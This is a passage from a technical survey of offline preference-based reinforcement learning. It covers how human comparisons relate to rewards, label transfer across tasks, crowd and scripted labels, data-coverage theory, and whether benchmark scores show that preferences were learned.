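Comparisons can work nearly as well as true rewards. On the Walker tasks, FB-PbRL averaged 699 with comparisons among 10,000 steps, while plain forward-backward representations averaged 720 with the true rewards of 10,000 steps. On Quadruped, FB-PbRL scored 826 and the reward-based version scored 562. But only FB-PbRL fine-tuned its networks for each task, so these results don't show that comparisons are more informative than rewards.

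The balance could be quite different with narrow recordings, such as those of physicians who nearly always follow the same protocol. Pretraining can overestimate the value of untried actions, as Q-learning does, and narrow data leave more actions untried. The imitation term used for the pen tasks suggests that narrower data need an additional constraint.

### Reusing preferences on a new task

FB-PbRL reuses what it has learned about a robot from one task to the next, but people still have to label comparisons for every task. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses preference labels from earlier tasks. People who judge different robot-arm tasks often favour the same qualities, such as a direct approach and smooth movement, so old labels may help with a new task.

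PrefO2O starts with 100 human labels for each of a few source tasks. An encoder turns each segment into a vector, and subtracting one vector in a pair from the other describes how the segments differ. A second network compresses these differences and is trained to make them statistically similar across tasks. When the robot practises a new task, the method matches each pair of its attempts with labelled pairs that differ in a similar way. It then copies their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches.

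PrefO2O needs no human labels for the new task, but it is only partly offline because the policy must train in a simulator. A reward model trains on the copied labels while the policy acts.

In simulation, PrefO2O outperformed earlier methods for transferring preferences. Using labels from a different robot arm lowered its performance by only 5 to 15 percentage points. After training in simulation, PrefO2O controlled a physical robot arm that stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, which matches raw movements instead of learned representations, succeeded in 2 of 10 stacking trials and 1 of 10 container trials.

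Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks must be related. If no source task involved a hot surface, a robot trained with labels that reward direct, smooth movement cannot learn to keep its arm away from one.

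## What a human comparison measures

All these methods need a rule that connects a person's choice between two segments to a reward, and most assume that people compare the total reward in each segment. If people judge in some other way, more labels will not correct the resulting error.

A surprising choice can have two explanations, which makes it hard to find out how people judge. Suppose a person rejects a robot that moved fast but looked clumsy. The person may be adding up rewards as assumed, but with a penalty for clumsiness that the researchers left out. Or the person may share the researchers' reward but judge the quality of the decisions instead of the total. Only an experiment in which the researchers know the person's reward can distinguish between these explanations.

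### Four rules and two clips

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car. In clip A, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In clip B, the car is about to crash but swerves and only scrapes the wall. Suppose each clip has three steps, with the following rewards. The value of a state is the highest expected return from that state onwards.

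| Clip | Value of first state | Rewards | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1, 1, 1 | −4 |
| B | 4 | 1, −3, 1 | 5 |

Under summed reward, also called partial return, a clip's score is Σ r(s, a). A scores 3 and B scores −1.

Contrastive preference learning is based on regret, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available: Σ ( V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ). In a deterministic environment, this equals the value of the first state, minus the return, minus the value of the last state. The regret is 5 − 3 + 4 = 6 for A and 4 + 1 − 5 = 0 for B.

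In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) assume that people give more weight to memorable moments. A clip's score is Σ wₜ rₜ, where the reward rₜ can depend on everything up to step t and the weight wₜ can depend on the whole clip. If the scrape has a weight of 0.8 and B's other steps have weights of 0.1 each, B scores 0.1 − 2.4 + 0.1 = −2.2. If A's steps have equal weights, A scores 1.

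*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward of each step depend on the next k steps of the clip. Speeding up might earn −1 instead of 1 if a wall comes next, and the scrape might earn 1 instead of −3 if the car then gets away. Clip A then scores −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and clip B scores 3.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of preferring A |
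|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 3 | −1 | 0.98 |
| Regret (with the sign reversed) | −6 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Memorable moments | 1 | −2.2 | 0.96 |
| Hindsight | −1 | 3 | 0.02 |

The predictions for summed reward and regret follow from the task. The other two predictions depend on numbers that a network would learn from the labels, and with different weights the memorable-moments rule could predict B. Both of these flexible rules also include summed reward as a special case, so a good fit by either one is weaker evidence about how people judge.

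Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays out 0.5 on average. Buying it has a regret of 0.5 even if it wins 100, because it was a bad decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the change in expected return as a separate rule. This change is the return plus the value of the last state, minus the value of the first, so the winning ticket scores 99. When outcomes don't depend on chance, it equals regret with the sign reversed.

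A judgment made in hindsight is based only on what happened up to the end of the clip. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference rule between summed reward and regret, in which people also judge a clip by what they expect to happen next. The rule does not assume that they know the best possible action.

### A test with a known reward

Knox and colleagues compared summed reward with regret by teaching people a reward and then asking for their preferences. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned to drive a delivery van around a grid for profit. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers dropped the 93 of 143 participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

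The table shows how well each rule predicted held-out labels. The last column converts the loss into the probability the rule typically assigned to the person's actual answer.

| Rule | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Return and state values with fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them very well. This is partly because some answers were ties, and no prediction can have a loss below 0.693 on a tie.

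Relative to a weight of 1 on the return, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the value of the last state and −0.53 on the value of the first. If people had judged clips by regret, these weights would be 1 and −1, and if they had judged by summed reward, both would be 0. People apparently cared about where a clip led almost as much as about the rewards within it, but adjusted for where it began only about half as much as regret would require.

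The choice of rule also mattered when there were few labels. With batches of roughly 20 to 90 labels, assuming regret led to a near-optimal policy more often than assuming summed reward. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always did. However, summed reward did this well only after the researchers added pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other, which helps to determine the constant that equal-length comparisons leave open. In the first round of data collection, before those pairs were added, its policies did worse than random movement.

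Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited labels, comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, while comparisons based on summed reward may not. For example, suppose a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize, and a safe option gives 0. A person who judges by summed reward and never errs ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. A person who judges by regret would prefer the safe option if the prize is 9 and the gamble if it is 11. When people judge by summed reward, the size of the prize affects only how often they make mistakes.

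The human test was limited to a single grid with no chance events. The researchers chose many pairs because the two rules disagree on them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Regret also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in an unfamiliar task.

What a label measures depends partly on the instructions, since people may not have one fixed rule either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed participants each clip's regret or summed reward, trained them to judge by one of these, or only changed the wording of the question. Showing the numbers or training people brought their choices close to the intended rule. Changing the wording worked for some rules and settings but not others. When participants had to apply their training in a new domain, their choices no longer conformed to one of the rules, perhaps because of fatigue.

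### Evidence for memorable moments

The evidence for Preference Transformer comes from the policies it produces, not from how accurately it predicts choices. Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves, comparing 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset. They also trained on labels from a scripted teacher. The plain reward model in the table adds up the rewards with equal weights:

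| Tasks | Scripted labels, plain model | Scripted labels, Preference Transformer | Human labels, plain model | Human labels, Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 26.3 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 79.6 | 80.1 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 77.3 | 77.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

On the hopping and walking robots, the plain model lost 17 points when people replaced the scripted teacher, while Preference Transformer gained almost 4. Much of the loss must have come from how Kim and colleagues trained the plain model, because when Hejna and Sadigh tuned a plain model on the same human labels, it did better than Preference Transformer over the robot datasets as a whole. If people judge in a way that the plain model cannot represent, that explains at most part of the loss.

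In the mazes, Preference Transformer was far ahead even with scripted labels, which follow summed reward by design, so its advantage there can't come mainly from modeling human judgment better.

Kim and colleagues also found that people and the scripted teacher often disagreed. In one pair, the scripted teacher chose a four-legged robot that had flipped over but was closer to the goal, and the person chose the other robot. But labellers had written instructions to mark down a robot that fell, even if it was closer to the goal. The disagreement may therefore show only that the scripted reward had no penalty for falling.

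There is better evidence that some preferences depend on what happened earlier. In a separate experiment, where the robot could practise, it learned to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward model given only the current step failed, presumably because it could not track the number of rotations.

The weights have some appeal, since they rose when a robot turned towards its goal or flipped over. However, Kim and colleagues use them only to predict choices. The policy trains on the unweighted rewards, so it does not optimise the score that people are assumed to have used in their judgements.

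### Evidence for hindsight

Gao and colleagues motivate their rule with another gamble, which has a 10% chance of a good outcome and a 90% chance of a bad one. The safe option earns 0. The four labelled pairs contain five gambles, three of which succeed by luck. A reward model that adds up independent rewards can then assign credit for the good outcomes to the gamble itself. In 500 runs, such a model overrated the gamble almost half the time.

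HPL first learns a reward for each action given what followed it, then averages that reward over the likely outcomes, as estimated from the unlabelled recordings. Since most gambles in those recordings fail, HPL consistently rated the safe option higher.

This is a good argument for using the unlabelled data, but it isn't evidence that people judge by hindsight. The labels in the example came from summed reward, and both models predicted all of them correctly. The models differed only in how they divided credit among the steps.

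HPL also did well with human labels that Kim and colleagues released. On four hopping and walking datasets, it averaged 90.0, compared with 77.7 for a plain reward model and 80.6 for Preference Transformer, all in Gao and colleagues' own implementation. On one pen-turning dataset, HPL scored 70.9, compared with 14.1 for the plain reward model and 11.2 for Preference Transformer. Both did worse there than imitating the preferred segments, which scored 36.4. These are again policy scores, and they combine the effects of the rule and the unlabelled data.

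### Scripted teachers

Most experiments avoid human labels because they are slow to collect. A scripted teacher can label thousands of pairs immediately, and researchers can use the known reward to evaluate the resulting policy. But the usual scripted teacher always picks the segment with the higher true return, so its labels contain no uncertainty or mistakes.

*B-Pref*, a benchmark that Lee, Smith and colleagues published in 2021, makes the teacher less perfect. It chooses A over B with probability

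logistic( β Σ γ^(H−t) (r_A,t − r_B,t) )

where H is the length of the segments. The perfect teacher has an infinite β and γ = 1. Five others each have one fault:

- A noisy teacher has β = 1, so it often errs when the returns are close.
- A careless teacher reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the comparison.
- A teacher that skips questions gives no answer if neither segment reaches a minimum return.
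- A teacher that declares ties does so if the returns differ by less than a threshold.
- A short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9, so the first step of a 50-step segment counts about 0.6% as much as the last.

Lee and colleagues found that existing methods, which could interact with the environment, performed fairly well with the perfect teacher but poorly with more realistic ones. All of these teachers judge a clip by the rewards inside it, so even the short-sighted one would ignore a wall just beyond the end of clip A. A method can therefore be robust to every fault in the benchmark and still fail with people who judge by regret.

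### Labels from a crowd

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected human labels on a larger scale. About 100 paid workers, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research, labelled recordings for 30 tasks. The workers received written instructions and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in questions that experts had already answered, and discarded labels from workers whose accuracy was too low.

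On a left-turn driving task, this procedure raised the workers' agreement with the experts to 98%. This is strong evidence that the workers understood the task, but it does not show how much people naturally agree, because the examples taught workers the experts' standards and the filter removed those who did not follow them.

The crowd's labels led to policies about as good as those from scripted labels. The averages below are for implicit Q-learning, the most consistent of the three offline algorithms tested:

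| Tasks | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels, plain model | Scripted labels, transformer | Crowd labels, plain model | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Mazes (6) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Robot hand (9) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |

The transformer follows the design of Preference Transformer. With crowd labels on the four mazes Kim and colleagues had used, the transformer averaged 51.1 and the plain model 51.7. The plain model's failure in the earlier study was therefore not inevitable.

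The results across all three algorithms and task groups weakly favour weighting. The transformer had the higher average in eight of nine cases with crowd labels, but in only four with scripted labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer captures key events in the way people do. However, each result averages only three runs, and some of the gaps are tiny.

Human labels had a clearer advantage where a reward was hard to write. In three driving scenarios, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 70% for a reward that combined eight factors. Crowd labels also led to higher scores than scripted ones in all five Atari games tested, but the differences in Boxing, Enduro and Pong were well within the variation between runs. In Breakout, the score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones.

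### Ties, mistakes and disagreement

An answer of "equal" can mean that both clips are good, that both are bad, or that the person can't decide. Knox and colleagues offered separate buttons for "same" and "can't tell" and discarded the "can't tell" answers. Kim and colleagues used one neutral option for both.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study that discouraged ties and displayed each clip's return above the animation to help its five volunteers settle close cases. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This shows that people cared about something missing from the reward, but it doesn't show which rule they used. Labels from such an interface also can't fairly test whether people judge clips by summed reward, because displaying the return nudges them towards doing so.

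Random mistakes may matter less than researchers often assume, at least among attentive people. Knox and colleagues allowed for a fixed rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this did not improve any rule's predictions. However, Knox and colleagues had already filtered out many careless participants.

Disagreement between people is a different problem, because collecting more labels does not remove it. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a fast robot and 40% always prefer a careful one. The Bradley–Terry model fits these labels with a difference in return of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, the same value it would fit if everyone slightly preferred speed. The resulting policy favors speed and does not reflect the preference of the other 40%.

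*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) separates the two problems in simulation by giving each simulated user a different criterion, then adding noise that changes 16% or 28% of the labels. Such tests show whether a method can recover different preferences, but not how much real annotators differ. The delivery study provides little evidence on this either, because more than half of its 1,245 distinct pairs had only one label.

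People may also have intransitive preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Summed reward, regret, memorable moments and hindsight all give each clip a single score, so none can represent such a cycle. If each choice appears once in the data, the best fit gives all three clips the same score and each choice a probability of 50%, just as it would if people had no preference.

### When the choice of rule matters

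In tests where researchers knew the person's reward, the evidence favours regret over summed reward as an explanation of people's choices. More precisely, it favours a rule that accounts for where a clip leads. The evidence that memorable moments and hindsight affect comparisons comes from policy scores, which also depend on the network, its tuning and the unlabelled data.

For some comparisons, no set of labels could distinguish regret from summed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the two make the same predictions when there are no chance events and the complete trajectories being compared start and end in the same state. Comparisons of hospital stays, such as those extracted from discharge summaries, don't meet these conditions, since patients arrive in different states and respond unpredictably to treatment. Regret and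 summed reward could therefore disagree about a sound treatment that ended badly. The delivery study had no chance events, so it can't show which one people follow in such cases.

It is also uncertain what human comparisons measure in robotics, because participants in the human studies were not taught the reward before giving their preferences. People can judge a robot's clip to be worse than its return suggests because of where it leads, how it looks, or one striking mistake.

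The wrong assumption does not always harm the learned policy, however. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), the learned reward then approximates the optimal advantage, and maximising it still leads to an equivalent best policy. A two-stage method can therefore tolerate this mistake if it fits the labels well, at least when all episodes have the same length. Contrastive preference learning has no such protection if people judge by summed reward, as in the earlier example of the robot getting up from the floor.

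## What the recorded data must cover

A fixed set of labels is consistent with many reward functions, even if people compare trajectories exactly as a method assumes. Several theorems bound how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one, given the number of labels and the contents of the recordings. They assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar known rule, that the true reward is one of the functions the learner considers, and that people compare complete trajectories of equal length. Most experiments use short segments instead.

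### Keeping every reward function that fits the labels

FREEHAND, the algorithm by Zhan and colleagues, keeps every reward function whose total preference loss is within a fixed slack of the minimum. In the earlier example, where 73 of 100 people preferred A to B, a slack of 2 keeps every function that gives A a return between 0.56 and 1.46 higher than B's. Four times as many labels would roughly halve the width of this range. If a behaviour is unlike anything in the labelled pairs, the returns that the remaining functions assign to it can differ by almost any amount.

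FREEHAND then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suppose two reward functions survive, and the learner has to choose between a cautious policy and a bold one. The average returns are:

| Reward function | Cautious policy | Bold policy | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| r₂ | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The worst case is 5 for the cautious policy and 2 for the bold one, so the learner chooses the cautious policy. A learner that used only r₁ because it fitted the labels slightly better would choose the bold policy, and would get 2 instead of 5 if r₂ were true. However, the cautious policy gets 3 less than the bold one if r₁ is true.

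The example also shows why FREEHAND subtracts the average return of a reference, here the recorded behaviour. If every return under r₂ were 10 higher, the worst-case returns would be 6 for the cautious policy and 9 for the bold one, so without the subtraction the bold policy would be chosen instead. With the subtraction, the increase cancels out. The cautious policy still scores 2 under r₁ and 1 under r₂, and the bold policy 5 and −2, so the cautious policy keeps the better worst case.

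The subtraction also provides a safety guarantee. The recorded behaviour has a lead of 0 over itself under every reward function, so if it is among the policies available to the learner, the chosen policy's worst-case lead cannot be negative. As long as the true reward is among the surviving reward functions, the chosen policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour, apart from sampling error in the reference average. This argument assumes a known transition rule. If the rule is unknown, FREEHAND also keeps a set of plausible transition rules and takes the worst case over both sets, which adds a second term to the bound.

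### How to measure coverage

The guarantee is weak if the recorded behaviour is poor. To show that the policy comes close to the best one, the theorems need the recordings to cover what the best policy would do. A concentrability coefficient measures this by dividing how often the best policy does something by how often it occurs in the recordings. There are two common versions:

- C is the largest such ratio for any state and action at any step.
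- C_traj is the largest such ratio for any complete trajectory.

Suppose a patient's state stays the same for five days, and the best policy gives drug X every day. If physicians choose each day's drug independently and pick X a quarter of the time, C is 4. Only 1 in 1,024 recordings has X on all five days, so C_traj is 1,024. For a 20-day stay, C is still 4, but C_traj is about a trillion.

As when the rewards are known, a pessimistic learner needs good coverage of only the best policy, or of whichever policy it is meant to match. Without pessimism, the recorded data would have to cover every policy under consideration.

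Zhu, Jiao and Jordan proved the first guarantee for offline preferences in 2023. Zhan and colleagues summarise it. The return of a trajectory is linear in a list of d known features, such as the total dose and the number of hours with low blood pressure, and the learner knows the transition rule. The number of labels needed for a shortfall of at most ε is then of the order of

C_lin² × exp(4BR) × d / ε²

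where B limits the size of the weights and R the size of the features. C_lin is large if the policy to be matched differs from the reference in a feature that hardly varied within the compared pairs. For example, suppose the average squared difference within a pair is 1 for the dose and 0.04 for low blood pressure, and the two differences are uncorrelated. Matching a policy that differs from the reference by 1 in low blood pressure then takes 25 times as many labels as matching one that differs by 1 in dose. The recordings do not need to contain any of that policy's trajectories, because what the learner finds out about a feature applies to every trajectory.

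FREEHAND extends this to arbitrary classes of reward functions, including neural networks. For each candidate function, its coefficient C_r compares two errors:

C_r = largest value of (error in the policy's average lead over the reference) / (root-mean-square error on the compared pairs)

The shortfall is then at most

constant × C_r × κ × √( log(number of reward functions) / number of labels )

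where κ depends on the preference model and the range of returns. For an infinite class, a measure of its complexity replaces the number of functions. With linear rewards, the result matches that of Zhu, Jiao and Jordan up to logarithmic factors.

If the reference comes from the recordings, C_r is at most √C_traj. It reaches this bound when the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, because one trajectory's return then gives no information about another's. Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in that case. But most of the methods described so far assume that rewards add up over steps, so covering individual steps might seem to be enough.

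### Additive rewards are not enough

Covering every step well isn't enough on its own. Zhan and colleagues construct a case with additive rewards where the recordings do this and the labels are still uninformative. In the simplest version, a patient receives drug X or Y on each of two days. One drug helps and earns a reward of 1 each day it is given, while the other earns 0. Half the recorded patients received X and then Y, and the other half Y and then X.

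| Treatment | Return if X helps | Return if Y helps | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Y, then X | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| X on both days | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Y on both days | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Every recorded patient has a return of 1 whichever drug helps, so each preference label is equally likely to favor either trajectory. If a policy's average return is v when X helps, it is 2 − v when Y helps. One of these averages is at most 1, so in that case the policy falls at least 1 short of the best possible return of 2, even with a million labels.

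Each drug appears in half the recordings on each day, so C is only 2. No recording contains the whole of the best treatment, so C_traj is infinite. If the recordings included the reward for each day, one patient's recording would be enough to show which drug helps.

### Why coverage of single steps can be enough

Ren and Xie (2026) nevertheless prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner can find a near-optimal policy from preferences when only C is small. They assume additive rewards, but rewards are also additive in the two-drug example, so additivity cannot explain the difference.

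The decisive assumption is that a single Markov policy generated the recorded data, so each choice depended only on the current state and the step. In the two-drug example, the state is the same on both days. A Markov policy that gives X half the time on each day chooses on the second day without regard to the first, so a quarter of patients would receive X twice. No Markov policy could produce both mixed treatments and no others.

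Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) explain in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a reward model that predicts the returns of recorded trajectories well may still be wrong about individual steps, because an overestimate early in a trajectory can cancel an underestimate later. A new policy might combine the first half of one recording with the second half of another, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling.

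Suppose, however, that many recordings pass through the same state. Under a Markov policy, what happens after that state is independent of what happened before it, given the state. If the errors before the state varied a lot, the errors after it could not consistently cancel them, and the predicted returns would be wrong for many recordings. So if the predicted returns are accurate, the errors on each side of the state must be nearly constant, and the predictions remain accurate when the first part of one recording is joined to the second part of another at that state.

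Ren and Xie use a sharper version of this result, where H is the number of steps:

(average total error under the new policy)² ≤ H × C × (mean squared total error on the recordings)

In the two-drug example, suppose a reward model overestimates X by 1 and underestimates Y by 1. If the recordings come from a Markov policy, the total error is 2 for a quarter of patients, −2 for another quarter and 0 for the rest, so its mean square is 2. A policy that always gives X has a total error of 2. The inequality holds because the square of that error, 4, is less than 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the recordings contain only the mixed treatments, the total error on them is 0 and the inequality fails. For preferences, the variance of the error replaces its mean square, because an error that is the same for every trajectory cancels out in comparisons.

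This assumption is easy to violate because many offline datasets pool recordings from several people or programs. If one physician always gives X and then Y, and another always gives Y and then X, each follows a Markov policy that varies with the day, but their pooled records are the bad case. Pooling does no harm if the state shows which of them was acting, as it might when an expert robot runs much faster than a novice.

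Adding the treatment history to the state makes the pooled records Markov again, but it doesn't add the missing information. The state on day two now includes "received X yesterday", and no patient in that state received X again, so C becomes infinite. Jia and colleagues note the same effect in language models, where the state usually contains all the text so far, so coverage of single steps is essentially the same as coverage of whole trajectories.

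### How the pairs are drawn

Ren and Xie also assume that the two trajectories in each pair are independent draws from the same behaviour policy. Zhan and colleagues allow them to come from different sources. This difference does not explain why Zhan and colleagues need more coverage, because both trajectories in their two-drug case come from the same source.

Choosing the two trajectories in each pair independently still matters. Suppose a Markov policy generated the recordings, but a researcher compares only patients who received the same drug on the first day. The first day's reward then cancels out of every comparison, so the researcher cannot learn which drug to start with, however many labels are collected. Matching similar patients may make the comparisons easier for clinicians, but it can hide the effect of whatever the researcher matched on.

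Methods that choose their own pairs, or that compare each new segment with a ranked list, also violate this assumption, so this theorem does not cover them. They may well learn faster than they would from random pairs.

### Pessimism without an explicit set

Finding the best worst-case policy over a large set of reward functions is computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set with a penalty. For a given policy, an opponent looks for the reward function that minimises

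(policy's lead over the reference) + β × (preference loss)

The opponent can choose a reward function under which the policy performs poorly, but it incurs a penalty if that function contradicts the labels. A larger β increases this penalty. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the opponent's reward function.

Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, adds a Q-function so that the learner does not need to know the transition rule. In each round, it does the following:

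1. It chooses a Q-function and a reward function together. They should give the current policy a low lead over the recorded actions while remaining consistent with each other, with the recorded transitions and with the labels.
2. It updates the policy by multiplying the probability of each action by exp(Q/η) and rescaling, where η controls the size of the change.

After many rounds, OPAC randomly picks one of the policies it has produced and follows it for a whole episode. The lead over the recorded actions serves the same purpose as FREEHAND's reference, so a constant added to the reward cancels here too. The guarantee requires a class of Q-functions that can represent the values that arise under every candidate reward. It also assumes that the algorithm finds the true minimum in the first step, which training neural networks by gradient descent does not ensure.

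Kang and Oh developed a more practical adversarial method, APPO, in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The version for neural networks fits one reward model to the labels and then leaves it fixed. It then trains two Q-networks adversarially, with a loss that uses both single recorded steps and pairs of trajectories. A value network and slowly changing copies of the Q-networks help keep training stable, as in many ordinary offline algorithms.

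Kang and Oh tested APPO on simulated robot-arm datasets of mixed quality with 500 or 1,000 labels. In three of the comparisons, its success rate was 32.4% against 15.8% for a plain reward-model baseline, 39.2% against 26.1%, and 14.6% against 8.5%. Each figure averages five runs, with standard deviations of up to 19 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It is encouraging that a method derived from this theory works with neural networks at all, but with success rates this low, it is far from guaranteeing a near-optimal policy.

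### The price of one answer per trajectory

Ren and Xie first study a learner that sees a noisy score for each trajectory, equal on average to its return. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, OPAC's shortfall from the best policy is of the order of

H² √(C / n)

for n trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. A shortfall of ε therefore requires about H⁴C/ε² trajectories. With a reward for every step, the corresponding lower bound in earlier work is H³/ε² when C is constant, so having only a total score costs an extra factor of H. Doubling the length of the episodes multiplies the number of trajectories by 16 instead of 8. If the acceptable shortfall doubles too, the number goes up by a factor of 4 instead of 2.

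They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴ factor. In their hardest case, each of the H steps offers two actions, one of which earns Δ more than the other. The recorded actions are random, so C is 2. Actions don't affect the next state, so there are no transitions to learn. Each trajectory's score is either 0 or H, with an average equal to the trajectory's return.

Choosing the better action at one step raises the probability of a score of H by Δ/H. Detecting such a small change takes about (H/Δ)² trajectories. A learner that cannot detect it will choose wrongly at many of the H steps and lose about HΔ in total. If we set ε = HΔ, the number of trajectories needed is about H⁴/ε².

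This case depends on both very noisy scores and the loss of detail about individual steps. If each score were the exact return, slightly more than H varied trajectories would be enough to identify the better action at every step.

OPAC's bound for preferences has the same H²√(C/n) term, multiplied by a factor that Ren and Xie treat as a constant of the preference model. But this factor depends on the range of returns, which grows with H. By their formula, at a temperature of 1, the factor is about 210 for 10-step episodes and 31,000 for 20-step episodes.

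Large differences in return all lead to nearly the same answers. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the better trajectory 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6. In 1,000 comparisons, they would choose the worse trajectory about seven times in the first case and two or three times in the second, so it takes many labels to tell these differences apart. FREEHAND's bound has the same problem, since κ rises from 9.5 to 150 as the range of returns increases from 2 to 5. Jia and colleagues regard this exponential growth as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model, not a weakness of their proof.

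A higher temperature reduces the problem, but it also makes every answer closer to random. Even at the best temperature for a given episode length, the factor in Ren and Xie's bound is about 2.1 × H, so the guaranteed error grows as H³ rather than H². The matching lower bound applies only to scores, so preferences may not be that much less informative than scores. Comparing short segments keeps the range of returns small, which may be one reason it works in practice.

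### When every step has to succeed

All the results that rely on coverage of single steps also assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. Ren and Xie show how badly learning can fail without this assumption. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, as when someone enters the code of a lock with H binary digits. If the recordings contain random attempts, each digit is correct half the time, so C is 2, but only one attempt in 2^H opens the lock.

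For a lock with H digits, a learner that sees only outcomes needs at least 2^(H−2) recordings to guarantee an average shortfall below 1/8. That is about 262,000 recordings for 20 digits and 268 million for 30. If the recordings showed whether each digit was correct, a single attempt would reveal the whole code.

Comparisons do not help if people judge only by success. Each answer then depends only on the two outcomes, so n labelled pairs contain no more information than 2n recorded outcomes, and in almost every pair both attempts have failed. But if an annotator can see partial progress and prefers the attempt with more correct digits, the rewards are additive again and far fewer labels are enough. So for a robot that must complete a sequence of operations, it could matter a great deal whether people compare only the final results or also how far each attempt got.

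Ren and Xie identify a class of objectives, between sums and all-or-nothing success, that can still be learned efficiently. The learner must know the rule that turns stepwise rewards into an outcome and be able to apply it backwards from the last step. For ordinary returns, the rule adds the current reward to the outcome of the remaining steps; for the lock, it multiplies them. The number of trajectories required depends on how different two sets of stepwise rewards can be while producing almost the same outcomes, and on how much of that difference disappears when the algorithm passes values back from one step to the one before. For the lock, two codes that differ in one digit give different outcomes for only two of the 2^H possible attempts, so it is almost impossible to tell them apart from outcomes.

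### Comparing actions instead of trajectories

Zhan and colleagues show that the data need not cover whole trajectories if people compare actions instead. They have a person look at one recorded state and choose between two actions. They assume that people judge an action by its Q-value under the best policy, so the probability of choosing each action depends on the difference between the two Q-values.

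The recordings then only have to include the states that the best policy would visit, and the questions have to cover the available actions in those states. Whoever designs the questions controls which actions they cover. The exponential factor is also usually smaller, because it depends on how much a single action can matter rather than on the full range of returns. If the best action beats every alternative by a fixed margin, the number of labels grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

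However, this moves much of the difficulty from the learner to the annotator, who must know how each action would turn out if the best policy took over afterwards. Annotators need similar knowledge to judge by regret. A clinician may be able to say which of two doses is better for a patient with low blood pressure, but when nobody knows the best treatment, judgments that depend on it are the hardest for people to make.

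## Whether benchmark scores show that preferences were learned

In most experiments, researchers judge a preference-based method by the true return of its policy in a simulator. On many popular offline datasets, a policy trained with rewards that contain no information can score about as well as one trained on the true rewards, so a good score on these datasets is not enough to show that the method learned what people wanted.

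### Training with the rewards hidden

Shin and colleagues checked 17 datasets from D4RL, the collection used in most earlier papers on offline preference learning. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and then trained policies as usual. The table lists true returns for six of the datasets, averaged over three runs with advantage-weighted regression. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy.

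| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Running robot, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Running robot, random movement | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20% |
| Traffic merging | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 58% |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87% |
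| Larger maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86% |

The last column measures how much the true rewards matter:

degradation = max(T − U, 0) / (T − L)

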